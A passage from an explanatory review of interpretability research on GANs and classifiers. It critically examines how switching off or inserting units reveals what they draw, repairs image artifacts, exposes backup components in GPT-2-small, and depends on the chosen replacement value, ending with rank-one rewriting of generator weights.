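b_j = a_j / √((a₁² + … + a_M²)/M + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Setting some of the values to zero makes the denominator smaller, which makes all the remaining values larger. If the ablated units accounted for 36 per cent of the sum of squares at a position, the others would grow by a factor of 1/√0.64, or 1.25. Any chair units among them would then have a stronger effect than before.

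To test whether this matters for the image, Liu and colleagues took control of the denominators in layers 4 to 13. They could ablate units while holding the denominators at their original values, so that the remaining units received no boost. Write u for the original units and β for the original denominators, u′ and β′ for their values after ablation, and Y for the resulting output. The effect of the rescaling is

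[Y(β′, u′) − Y(β′, u)] − [Y(β, u′) − Y(β, u)]

The first bracket is the change that ablation makes with the new denominators, and the second is the change it makes with the old ones. Their difference is an interaction, the part of the joint effect left after subtracting the separate effects of the ablation and the rescaling.

The rescaling filled the gap that the ablation had left. When chair units were ablated, it brought back chairs, and when painting units were ablated, it brought in other objects such as doors. The same process could explain why paintings sometimes replaced windows in *GAN Dissection*, although Liu and colleagues tested only conference rooms. They claim that their design guarantees a solid and comprehensive account of the mechanism, but this is too strong. One of the four terms, Y(β′, u), combines original units with denominators from an ablated run, a state that the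 generator never reaches by itself. Other kinds of GAN also may not have this rescaling step.

Given these results, chairs in conference rooms probably survive because other units also produce them and the generator boosts those units when some are missing. Bau and colleagues could still be right, since the presence of chairs in nearly every conference room may be why so many units came to produce them. An object that is almost always present but depends on few units would distinguish the two explanations. Ceiling lights may be such an object, because most conference rooms have them and they were easily removed. But a single class is weak evidence, and lights may be out of frame in many photographs.

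A simpler experiment would distinguish the two mechanisms, though not their causes. Researchers could ablate 50, 100 or 200 chair units instead of 20. If the chairs vanished while the rest of the room stayed intact, the chairs had depended on a larger set of units in layer 4. If the chairs still appeared after researchers ablated every unit with a measurable effect on them, the later layers would probably be rebuilding them from the surroundings.

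### One weight per unit

This research also studied units in groups. The search changes all 512 units together, so each weight reflects what a unit does while the others are changing too. The interventions also act on sets of units. Bau and colleagues state on their project website that unit 365 of a church generator draws trees, but each button in the site's painting tool switches 20 units.

The search nevertheless produces a ranking with only one number per unit. Two units may both have high weights because each adds its own share of a tree or because neither has any effect without the other, and the ranking would look the same. The experiment with growing sets of tree units doesn't settle this either. The drop in tree area when the twelfth unit is switched off depends on which 11 are already off, so it doesn't measure the effect of the twelfth unit alone.

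To find out how the effects of units in a set combine, researchers would have to ablate parts of the set and compare the results. A set of 20 units has 190 pairs and just over a million subsets. Testing every subset on thousands of images would take a lot of computation, but testing only the pairs would not.

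## Can switching off units repair bad images?

Generators also produce unrealistic details, called artifacts, such as a stain across a bedroom wall or a church with the sky showing through it. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues looked for the units responsible for these artifacts and set those units to zero, much as they did with trees and chairs.

### Twenty units in ten minutes

The segmentation network has no class for artifacts, so people inspected the images by eye. For each of the 512 units in layer 4, Bau and colleagues looked for visible faults in the ten images, from a sample of 1,000, where the unit was most active. This took about ten minutes in total, and they found 20 units that they suspected of causing faults. They report that ablating these 20 removed the faults and left the rest of the picture unchanged.

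They measured the improvement with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* describes as one of the most widely used metrics for GANs. Each image goes through Inception, an image classifier whose internal values serve as a description of the image. FID compares the means and covariances of these values between real and generated images, using the same formula as the Fréchet Segmentation Distance.

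If each image were described by one number, FID would be the squared difference between the means for real and generated images plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. If that number averaged 5 in real images and 8 in generated ones, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, FID would be 9 + 1 = 10. A lower FID is better. FID always describes a collection of images.

Bau and colleagues compared 50,000 real images with 10,000 generated ones:

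| Units ablated | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 43.16 |
| 20 flagged by people | 27.14 |
| 20 chosen at random | 43.17 |

They also collected 20,000 judgements from crowdworkers on whether the altered image looked more realistic than the original. The workers preferred the altered image 72.4 per cent of the time. When the ablated units were chosen at random, they preferred it 49.9 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give.

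Bau and colleagues chose the 10,000 images because the flagged units were highly active in them, so the drop of 16 points applies to images that were especially likely to have faults. An average image has less room to improve. The researchers give no figure for the generator's output as a whole, which they would need to support their remark that this simple change beats state-of-the-art GANs.

The selection also affects the FID. A collection picked for the activity of 20 units probably contains too many images of a few kinds, which raises its FID even if every picture looks fine. Switching the units off could then lower the FID just by making the mix of images more typical. The crowdworkers compared each image with its own original, so their preference is better evidence that the pictures improved. In *On the Units of GANs*, Bau and colleagues give different figures for the same kind of test,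 with FID falling from 52.87 to 32.11 and a preference of 79.0 per cent, but the proportional drop in FID is about the same.

### Choosing the units automatically

Bau and colleagues also tried to identify the bad units without human inspection. For each unit, they took the 10,000 images in which it was most active, out of 200,000 generated, and calculated the FID of that subset. Most units scored well and a few stood out as bad. The 20 worst included 10 of the 20 that people had flagged. Ablating these 20 worked almost as well as ablating the flagged units, with an FID of 27.6. Ablating all 30 units in either set brought it to 26.1.

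So the ten units that only the score picked could replace the ten that only people picked with similar results, and ablating both groups added little. Perhaps the ten units common to both sets cause most of the faults, or the other two groups contribute to the same faults. Ablating only the common ten would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

A unit can also have a bad FID because its images are unusual rather than flawed. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (Tousi, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) found an example in a generator of church images, where unit 134 of layer 6 had the fifth-worst FID of 512 units, but the images in which it was most active look natural.

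They returned to human labels, this time marking 2,000 generated images as normal or faulty, and trained a classifier to distinguish normal generated images, faulty ones and real photographs. In Progressive GAN's output, 17 per cent of churches, 39 per cent of faces and 41 per cent of bedrooms were faulty, although the criteria were broad enough to include a bedroom without a bed. They then used a technique called Grad-CAM to mark the regions that contributed most to an image being classified as faulty. A unit's defective score is the average IoU between these regions and the places where the unit is most active. This is the same procedure as in *Network Dissection*, with "artifact" as the class.

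Ablating the 20 units of layer 6 with the highest defective scores removed a shadow from a church that ablating the FID-chosen units had left in place. Neither ablation repaired a hole in a wall or a broken texture. Several units shared the texture fault, and both lists of 20 had missed some of them. Ablating 15 texture units that the researchers picked by hand removed the fault. Making the list longer didn't work well, because ablating more units shrank a stain in the corner of one picture but also degraded the trees and the church.

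Tousi and colleagues therefore weakened units in layers 1 to 6 instead of erasing them in one layer. In each layer they took the fifth of the units with the highest defective scores, about 100 units, and multiplied their values by

0.9 × (1 − defective score)

with the scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A unit with a score of 0.4 keeps 54 per cent of its value. Each layer computes its output from the weakened output of the layer before. The FIDs below are for 1,000 images per generator:

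| Images | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, unrepaired | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units chosen by FID ablated | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units chosen by defective score ablated | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Units weakened in six layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

The automatic method from *GAN Dissection* made the faces worse. Weakening units in six layers worked best for every generator, but it closed 94 per cent of the FID gap between faulty and normal images for churches and only 23 per cent for faces. Yet when people relabelled 500 repaired images from each generator, they judged similar shares of churches and faces to be normal (54.5 and 53 per cent). FID is evidently a poor guide to how many images still have a visible fault. The raters saw some improvement in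 most images, from 86 per cent of churches to 96 per cent of faces.

This repair involves roughly 600 units, compared with 20 in *GAN Dissection*. It works better, but it is much weaker evidence of where in the network a fault comes from.

### Looking for signs inside the generator

Two later studies, from a group that shares members with Tousi's, looked for properties of the network's activity that would reveal faults without labels. Both work with single cells of a unit's feature map and call each cell a neuron.

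Choi, Chang and Choi (2022), in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, counted how often each cell is active. They ran 30,000 random latent vectors through StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, and recorded the share for which a cell's value was above zero. Faulty images had many active cells that are rarely active otherwise. The researchers then set cells in three early layers to zero, choosing them by how often they are active:

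| Cells set to zero | FID, faces |
|---|---|
| None | 48.9 |
| Active in at most 10% of images | 40.3 |
| Active in at most 30% | 29.6 |
| Active in at most 50% | 38.5 |
| Active in at most 70% | 277.7 |
| Active in more than 70% | 155.1 |
| Random | 178.0 |

The difference between FIDs of 29.6 and 178.0 is good evidence that rare cells matter for the faults. Smaller changes in FID are weaker evidence. In the first of the three layers alone, ablating random cells lowered the FID to 43.5, slightly better than the 44.9 from ablating cells active in at most 30 per cent of images.

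In *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, Jeong, Han and Choi (2021) asked how far the latent vector can change before a cell stops being active. They moved one coordinate of the vector at a time, found the nearest point on each side where the cell's value reached zero, and measured the curvature of the parabola through those two points and the starting value. For a cell with a starting value of 6, the curvature is −1.5 if the value reaches zero after a step of 2 in either direction, but only −0.06 if it takes a step of 10. Cells in faulty regions tended to have sharp peaks, like the first example.

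Jeong and colleagues scored 10,000 images from each of seven generators by the total sharpness of their cells, then tried to repair the 1,000 with the highest scores by weakening 100 units per layer up to layer 4. The realism score, which rates a single image by how close its features are to those of real photographs, rose for five generators, most clearly for StyleGAN2's faces, from 1.069 to 1.097. It fell for Progressive GAN's bedrooms (from 1.017 to 1.002) and churches (from 1.012 to 1.000). Tousi and colleagues had their largest gains in FID on these two generators, so the human labels may have been worth the effort, though the two studies used different measures. Jeong and colleagues say that severe faults may need something more sophisticated than simple ablation. Among StyleGAN2's horses, the images with the highest sharpness scored slightly better on realism than those with the lowest,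 so sharpness did not always identify the worse images.

### What else the units do

Neither rarity nor a sharp peak is necessarily a fault. The cat pictures with the most rare cells included many failures but also most of the variety, while those with the fewest were clean and very similar. When Choi and colleagues ablated every cell active in at most half of the images, StyleGAN2's faces kept their basic structure but lost their individual character. When they extended the ablation to deeper layers, most of the background disappeared and the hairstyle changed. Rare cells evidently help to draw ordinary details too.

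Tousi and colleagues found the same problem with glasses. In some portraits with a faulty background, the repair also removed the person's glasses or sunglasses. They suspect that the classifier had wrongly learned to associate glasses with faults. If so, the method had marked units as defective for producing a normal feature. Other repairs turned a face to a different angle or changed the structure of a church.

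A user can avoid some of these side effects by watching the image change as units are switched off. *An Interactive Tuning Method for Generator Networks Trained by GAN* (Zhou and Yamaguchi, 2022) describes a tool in which the user scribbles over an unwanted region. The tool ranks units by their highest or average activation there, and the user switches them on and off until the picture looks right, usually in under five minutes. In a StyleGAN2 trained on cats, switching off two units removed a watermark, and switching off one more removed a caption. Both also disappeared from other images. Removing a pattern from a bedcover required switching off 20 units in four layers, which also changed the cover's colour and wrinkles. The paper shows examples but reports no FID or success rate.

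In the Progressive GAN trained on bedrooms, Zhou and Yamaguchi removed a stain from a wall by switching off unit 349 of layer 2 alone. In another picture, they switched off the same unit together with unit 15 to remove an unwanted object, and a bedside table and a bed throw vanished too. Unit 15 may have caused those extra losses, since they don't report ablating the two units separately. But someone who had seen only the first picture would have called unit 349 a stain unit.

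To protect such objects, the tool lets the user mark a second region to keep, and ranks each unit by

r = r₁ − max(r₂, 0)

where r₁ is its relevance to the unwanted region and r₂ its relevance to the protected one. In the bedroom picture, this led to a single unit in layer 3 that removed the unwanted object and spared the furniture.

### Where the faults come from

Even when switching off units repairs an image cleanly, it doesn't explain why the generator learned to draw the fault. Tousi and colleagues found that the discriminator's scores for faulty and normal Progressive GAN faces largely overlapped. Training adjusts the generator to raise these scores, so it does little to remove a fault that barely lowers them. However, they looked at a finished discriminator, and earlier ones may have behaved differently.

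Jeong and colleagues offer a partial account of how training could leave such faults behind. They approximate both networks as linear around one latent vector, so that the discriminator's output is a sum of contributions, one from each cell of a layer. A training step changes a cell's value h to

h + δ‖p‖²

where p is the output of the previous layer and δ has the same sign as the effect of raising h on the discriminator's output. If an active cell makes the image look less real, δ is negative and its value falls. Repeated over many latent vectors, this shrinks the range in which the cell is active. If training ends before the range has gone completely, a small peak remains, and a latent vector that lands on it produces an artifact.

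This would explain why the suspicious cells are rarely active and sharply peaked. But the derivation covers one small step of the original GAN's training, and the researchers followed the process during actual training for only one hand-picked unit. They call the theoretical reasons an open question.

The causes of two other faults are better known, but ablation revealed neither. The cat generator draws watermarks because many of its training photographs had them, so the units that draw them were doing what training rewarded. The first StyleGAN often produced blobs that looked like drops of water. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* reports that StyleGAN's developers attributed the blobs to how the network normalises its feature maps, and that they rebuilt that step for StyleGAN2 instead of switching off units.

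## Does switching off a unit measure what it contributes?

When Bau and colleagues switched off 20 tree units, about half of the tree area disappeared. Those units contribute half of the trees only if the other units contribute the same amount whether the 20 are on or off, and if setting a unit to zero removes its contribution without otherwise affecting later layers. Both assumptions can fail, and researchers have tested them mostly on classifiers and language models.

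### Two units and one door

Take the earlier example of two units, a and b, that both have the value 1 and alone determine the area y of a door. Write y(1,1) for the area with both units on and y(1,0) for the area with b set to zero. Their interaction is

y(1,1) − y(1,0) − y(0,1) + y(0,0)

The door below has an area of 1 in every row before any ablation.

| Rule for the area | a off | b off | Both off | Sum of separate losses | Interaction |
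|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| a × b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | +1 |

The losses from switching off each unit separately add up to the whole door only in the first row, because either unit can replace the other under max(a, b), and the door requires both under a × b.

One remedy is to average a unit's effect over every order in which the units could be switched on. This average is the Shapley value, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) lists among the ways to combine many ablations. It gives each unit 0.5 in all three rows. The scores now add up to the units' total effect on the door, but they no longer distinguish units that can replace each other from units that work only together.

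Testing pairs would distinguish them here, and the 512 units of layer 4 form 130,816 pairs, which is manageable. But if three units are interchangeable, so that the area is max(a, b, c), switching off any two leaves the door intact, and all pairwise interactions are zero. A complete account of n units needs the output for all 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, or about 10¹⁵⁴ for layer 4. Whether ablating units one at a time is good enough therefore depends on how much redundancy real networks have.

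### The dispute over classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units that respond mainly to one class are the ones a classifier depends on. They measured each unit's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activity for the class that activates it most and μ_rest its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the classifier's error on test images rose.

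Morcos and colleagues compared units' selectivity with the damage caused by switching them off in three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. Selectivity was a poor guide to the damage. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 for the digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10. The negative correlation means that more selective units tended to matter less, although it came almost entirely from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading.

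Redundancy could explain such a result, because a selective unit looks unimportant when ablated alone if another unit duplicates it. Dropout, a common training technique, can encourage such copies. It switches off a random share of the units at each training step, which does less damage if the network stores the same information in several units. Morcos and colleagues trained digit classifiers with dropout of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. The classifiers lost little training accuracy until the share of ablated units exceeded the share dropped in training. Beyond that point, those trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on correct ones. This fits the idea that a network that has to memorise its training data makes only enough copies to tolerate the dropout used in training.

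Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied within months, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, that the problem was how damage had been measured. They ablated single units in classifiers trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of scenes in 365 classes. Removing a unit that responded to beds, in the last convolutional layer of a Places classifier, lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 per cent and on bedrooms by 15 per cent. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

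Zhou and colleagues therefore scored each unit by how much its ablation damaged the worst-affected class. For more than half of the units in that layer, ablation reduced some class's accuracy by over 10 per cent, and ablating a waterfall unit reduced accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 per cent. Selectivity predicted this score, although it had predicted overall damage very badly. The largest of 365 changes will usually look sizeable even for a unit whose ablation only adds noise, so the score needs a baseline. To provide one, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random and ablated the resulting mixtures of units, which damaged the worst-affected class less than ablating real units did.

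They agreed with Morcos and colleagues that no single unit matters much for overall accuracy. The two papers measured different things, and Morcos and colleagues had warned that their result might not extend to units selective for features rather than classes.

Zhou and colleagues also ablated units in groups, each time adding the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units lowered that accuracy by about 28 per cent and removing ten lowered it by more than 40 per cent, while removing random units made a negligible difference. When they trained a network with dropout on the same layer, removing any single unit did much less damage, and fewer units matched a nameable concept. So how much single-unit ablation can reveal depends partly on how the network was trained.

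### Removing sets of units

Bau and colleagues ran the ski resort experiment for each of the 365 scene classes that their classifier recognised. For each class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by the damage caused by removing each one alone. They ranked the units on training images and tested on different images, so a unit could not rank highly because of chance effects in the test images.

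The four units that mattered most for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The test was to tell ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing scores 50 per cent:

| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Top 4 | 64.0% | – |
| Top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

In the second row from the bottom, the network lost nearly all its ability to recognise ski resorts but its overall accuracy hardly changed, which illustrates the same point as the bed unit. The results for the other classes were similar. Removing each class's top 20 units left an average accuracy of 53.0 per cent, and keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points.

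These figures show that few classes in this layer had a complete substitute outside their top 20 units. Under the max rule, removing just one of a set of perfect substitutes does no damage, so a ranking by separate damage would place them low. They would remain after the top 20 were removed, and accuracy would hold up. Instead, it fell almost to chance for nearly every class. The experiment doesn't show how the effects within each set of 20 combine, because Bau and colleagues don't compare the joint damage with the sum of the separate damages.

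### Backups

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in a language model, GPT-2-small, and found severe redundancy. The task is to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Earlier research had traced the correct answer, "Mary", to three attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another. The model scores "Mary" 2.57 points above "John", and ablating all three heads lowers this margin by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Ablating all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

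Gong and colleagues proved that no measurement of single units in the intact network is guaranteed to find such backups. In principle, a backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activity, the same gradient and no ablation effect. Their method therefore ablates each unit u outside a known set S twice, once with S present and once with S removed, and ranks the units by how much the effect grows. In the example with max(a, b), ablating b does nothing while a is on and removes the whole door once a is off.

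The change in u's effect when S is removed equals the sum of all u's interactions with S, whether they involve two units or ten, so there is no need to compute each one. With 20 units removed and 492 left to test, the method needs 986 runs per image instead of one for every combination of units. It does require a good choice of S. If the area is max(a, b, c) and S contains only a, then b still seems irrelevant because c maintains the area when b is removed.

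On GPT-2-small, the method separated the eight known backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact network scored 0.665. Gong and colleagues then repeated the test with 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, and the score dropped to about 0.40. The method therefore detects the backups only when the heads they back up are removed, not after other damage of similar size.

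Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute the word "backup" in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, arguing that nothing switches on when a component is ablated. In their account, some components always push against a signal, and removing the signal also removes the push. They tested this on four language models that judge statements true or false. One or two neurons carried between 53 and 57 per cent of each model's verdict. As the researchers weakened those neurons step by step, 68 of the 81 later components they tested responded in proportion, and 52 of those 68 worked against the neurons. A backup that switches on would have shown a flat response up to some point and then a rise.

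This suggests another way for chairs to survive ablation in the conference-room generator. Besides other units that draw chairs, there may be units that normally suppress chairs and do so less when the chair signal weakens. The rescaling that Liu and colleagues studied in Progressive GAN also runs all the time and only looks like repair after an ablation. Its effect evidently varies in size between networks. It brought back chairs in the conference-room generator, but Ahmad and colleagues found that the corresponding step in their language models explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked.

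### Zero is also a value

Suppose a unit's values range from 2 to 6 in every image the generator makes. Setting it to zero gives the later layers an input that never occurred in training, and this unfamiliar input causes part of the damage. Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the effect of misleading information "spoofing". Their example is a classifier that relies on one component to choose between two labels. If the component is truly missing, the best prediction is 50 per cent for each label, which gives a loss of 0.69. If the component instead takes the value it has for the other label, the classifier assigns 100 per cent to the wrong label and the loss is infinite. An ablation that did the second would greatly overstate the component's contribution.

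They compared the usual replacement values with a new one, the optimal constant a*:

a* = the a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the model's normal output for input X, M(X, a) is its output when the component has the value a, and L measures how far apart the two are. Since a* is the same for every input, it carries no information about any of them. Any damage beyond that of a* must therefore be spoofing. Li and Janson measured the damage for each of the 156 main components of GPT-2-small, on the task with Mary and John:

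| Replacement | Value | Average damage | Optimal damage as a share of this, median component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.058 | 11% |
| Mean | The component's average over inputs | 0.041 | 33% |
| Resampled | Its value for another random input | 0.056 | 18% |
| Optimal | a* | 0.0035 | 100% |

By definition, the optimal constant can't do more damage than the others in the table, so only the size of the gap is informative. For a typical component, about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation did not come from losing the component's information.

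Optimal ablation has two weaknesses of its own. Li and Janson acknowledge that the chosen constant may activate dormant mechanisms, but they doubt that a model would have many, because redundancy is wasteful. However, the eight backup heads were found in the same model and on the same task that they studied. The method also does not measure what a unit contributes by having the same value in every image. If the door's area is a × b and a is always 1, then the optimal constant a* is also 1 and the measured damage is zero, even though setting a to 0 would remove the door.

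The simpler replacement values don't rank the same way in every network. In GPT-2-small, replacing activations with their mean did less damage than setting them to zero. In the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Morcos and colleagues, using the mean did significantly more damage, so they used zero. This is probably because many units in such a classifier are off for most images, which makes zero an ordinary value for them and the mean an unusual one.

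Ahmad and colleagues show why zero can have different effects even on one component. They take two inputs x and x′ that differ only in the answer, and express any replacement value v as a dose

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint of the component's two natural values, and Δ is its value for x′ minus its value for x. A dose of 1 leaves the component as it was, 0 removes the signal, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite answer. Suppose the values are 6 for x and 2 for x′. Setting the component to zero is then a dose of −2 for x, twice as far in the wrong direction as a complete swap. For x′ the same zero is a dose of +2, which strengthens the original signal instead of removing it. An average over many inputs would mix the two.

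The choice of replacement value matters even more when researchers keep a few components and replace everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of language models, kept only the components it had identified as responsible for a prediction. The prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases when zeros replaced the other components, and in 3 per cent when resampled values did. Zeroing also removes the components that counteract the prediction, which makes the remaining ones look more effective than they are.

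The same effect could have helped the ski resort classifier reach 77.7 per cent accuracy with only 20 units, since Bau and colleagues set the other 492 to zero. They note that accuracy on a single class can rise when the least important units are removed. The finding that the top 20 units are nearly sufficient might therefore depend on this effect, though the finding that they are necessary does not.

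Researchers still don't agree on what value should replace a unit's output when it is switched off. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for a model but uses it anyway, and repeats the main experiments with the mean as a check.

### What carries over to generators

The objection that overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class applies least to this work on GANs. Bau and colleagues measured generators one object class at a time from the beginning, as Zhou and colleagues recommended for classifiers. The objection applies more to the repair experiments, because FID is an overall score and could hide the loss of a rare object.

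The redundancy objection certainly applies to GANs. The living-room generator had 65 units for sofas, and chairs remained in conference rooms even with the 20 units that affected them most switched off. Bau and colleagues answered part of the objection by ablating units in sets. Removing 20 units together captures every interaction among those 20, but none of their interactions with the other 492. The method of Gong and colleagues could fill this gap by switching off the 20 chair units and then measuring what each remaining unit does to the chairs that are left. Liu and colleagues ranked the units only in the intact generator, where a perfect backup has no effect to measure.

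Averaging over thousands of images keeps one unusual image from distorting the result, but it doesn't correct for redundancy. If two units can compensate for each other in every image, switching off either one alone has an average effect of zero. If the second unit compensates for the first in half of the images and is inactive in the rest, the average is half the first unit's full effect, which is wrong for both groups of images.

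Comparisons with random units partly address the worry that zeroing units puts the layer into a state that training never produced. Switching off 20 random units does this too, yet it left the FID unchanged, while switching off the artifact units improved it. So unfamiliar states alone don't explain the improvement. But the random units may be less active than the artifact units, so zeroing them may disturb the layer less. A stricter control would choose random sets that change the layer as much as the artifact units do, much as Gong and colleagues matched their sets of heads.

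For trees, zero may be close to the right value. If a tree unit is near zero wherever there is no tree, setting it to zero imitates a normal treeless position, which fits the realistic pictures that Bau and colleagues obtained. But if a unit is never near zero, setting it to zero gives it a value it never normally takes. The optimal constant wouldn't be a good substitute, because it keeps the pictures as close as possible to the originals, trees included. A better choice might be the unit's average over positions without trees, the counterpart of the constant that Bau and colleagues used to insert trees. The generator studies described above all moved units to zero or part of the way there, and none compared zero with a mean or resampled value on the same units.

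*Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (2018) uses resampled values for a different purpose, to find groups of channels that control separate aspects of a picture. It makes hybrid images, in which some channels of a layer take their values from one latent vector and the rest from another. The same technique could test whether the 20 tree units are sufficient to produce trees, without zeroing the other 492. An experimenter could copy the tree units' values from a church with trees into one without, then count the tree pixels that appear.

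## Why does the same unit act differently in different places?

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues found that the effect of activating door units depended on the location. When they inserted the same values at different positions in church pictures, the result ranged from a well-drawn door to no visible change.

### A door on a wall, none in the sky

Bau and colleagues used the 20 units of layer 4 that the search had picked for doors. At one of the 64 positions in the layer's grid, they set each of these units to the average value it takes where the generator draws doors. They left the rest of the layer unchanged, so an insertion changed at most 20 of its 32,768 numbers.

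Doors appeared on buildings, and the paper shows five examples. The inserted values were identical, but the doors differ in size, angle, material and style to suit each building. So the 20 units can't contain a full description of a door. They help determine whether a door appears, and other parts of the picture determine what it looks like.

At most positions, the insertion produced no door. Bau and colleagues averaged the effect separately for each class of background. Doors appeared on buildings, particularly where there was already a window or brickwork, and existing doors became larger. No doors appeared in the sky or on trees. An average over all positions, such as the average causal effect, would not show these differences.

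The door units are probably close to zero in the sky, where the generator doesn't draw doors. If so, setting them to their door values changes them at least as much there as on a wall, so a weaker intervention doesn't explain why no door appears. The door units and the units for their surroundings behave more like a × b than like (a + b)/2 in the earlier two-unit example.

### Following the signal through the layers

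To see what happens after an insertion, Bau and colleagues repeated it at a sample of positions and measured how much each later layer changed. Units differ in scale, so they divided the change in each unit by that unit's average magnitude. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.25 for a unit that averages 2, and 0.05 for one that averages 10. They then averaged these scaled changes over all the units in each layer.

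The small change at layer 4 grew in later layers and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14, the last before the network converts its features to colours, inserting a door near buildings had a larger effect than inserting one near trees or sky. Bau and colleagues say that later layers can suppress a door that does not fit its context.

"Veto" suggests that something cancels the signal, but the measurements don't require that. Suppose a unit in layer 5 adds a door signal d to a building signal b and subtracts 1.5. As in Progressive GAN, negative results shrink to a fifth of their size. Inserting the door raises d from 0 to 1:

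| Position | Before insertion | After insertion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall (b = 1) | −0.5, reduced to −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Sky (b = 0) | −1.5, reduced to −0.3 | −0.5, reduced to −0.1 | 0.2 |

The same insertion has three times as much effect on the wall as in the sky, even though nothing in the sky opposes it. Several layers of such units could make the difference much larger. Alternatively, some units might respond to sky and subtract from the door signal, cancelling it in the ordinary sense. Progressive GAN's rescaling could also contribute, because it shrinks a signal more at positions where the other units have large values. The average size of the change in a layer is compatible with all three explanations.

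It's also unclear which part of the context prevents a door from appearing in the sky. The neighbouring positions represent sky, but so do the other 492 units at the position of the insertion. Those units probably matter, since inserting all 512 at one position usually produces the object. Bau and colleagues don't report whether this works for doors in the sky. If it did, that would suggest the 492 units normally prevent a door there; otherwise, the surrounding positions would be the more likely cause.

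Bau and colleagues wrote that their method could not explain why a door cannot be inserted in the sky or how the generator suppresses the signal in later layers. They concluded that further work would have to look at the relationships between layers. An explanation of the missing door would therefore have to describe how the weights determine one layer's values from those of the layer before it.

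### A layer as a memory

Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied the generator's weights in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*. *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022) links this work to the failed door insertions. If a door can appear on a wall but not in the sky, the generator has presumably learned a rule about where doors go, and one way to test whether such rules exist is to change them.

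The method depends on a different way of describing a layer. The arithmetic of the filters stays the same, but each input position now contributes to a 3 by 3 patch of output positions, and overlapping patches add up. Bau and colleagues call the values of all units at one input position a key, k, and the patch it produces a value, v. For a layer with 512 units before it and 256 units of its own, k has 512 numbers, v has 256 × 3 × 3 = 2,304, and the weights form a table W with

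v = Wk

In this description, the layer is a memory that returns a stored value for each key. The researchers found that one key closely matches similar places in many different images, such as the tops of towers. When they set all other positions to zero, the value for a key produced a recognisable shape in a small region.

A rule is then a pair: wherever this key occurs, draw that shape. To change a rule, the researchers look for new weights W₁ that return a new value v\* for the key k\* and change the values of all other keys as little as possible. If K and V contain the existing keys and values as columns, the problem is to

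minimise ‖V − W₁K‖², subject to W₁k\* = v\*

The solution adds a single term to the original weights W₀:

W₁ = W₀ + Λdᵀ, where d = C⁻¹k\* and C = KKᵀ

The vector d determines which keys the edit affects, and Λ determines what it adds to their values. Every row of Λdᵀ is a multiple of d, so the edit is a rank-one change. The layer has 1,179,648 weights, but once d is fixed, only the 2,304 numbers in Λ remain to be chosen.

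The matrix C records how strong the features are across all keys and how they vary together. Dividing by it makes the edit rely on what is unusual about the chosen key. Suppose keys have only two features. The first is strong all over a church, and the second is strong mainly at the tops of towers. A dome has the key (1, 1) and a plain wall has (1, 0). Let C have 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The aim is to raise one output, the amount of tree, from 0 to 1 at the dome:

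| Direction of the edit | Λ | Added at the dome | Added at the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| k\* = (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| d = C⁻¹k\* = (1/9, 1) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

Both edits put a tree on the dome, but the first also puts half a tree on every wall. Using d reduces this side effect to a tenth of a tree.

Real layers include nonlinear steps, so the formula no longer gives Λ directly. Bau and colleagues keep the direction d and search for the Λ that brings the layer's actual output closest to v\*.

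### Turning domes into trees

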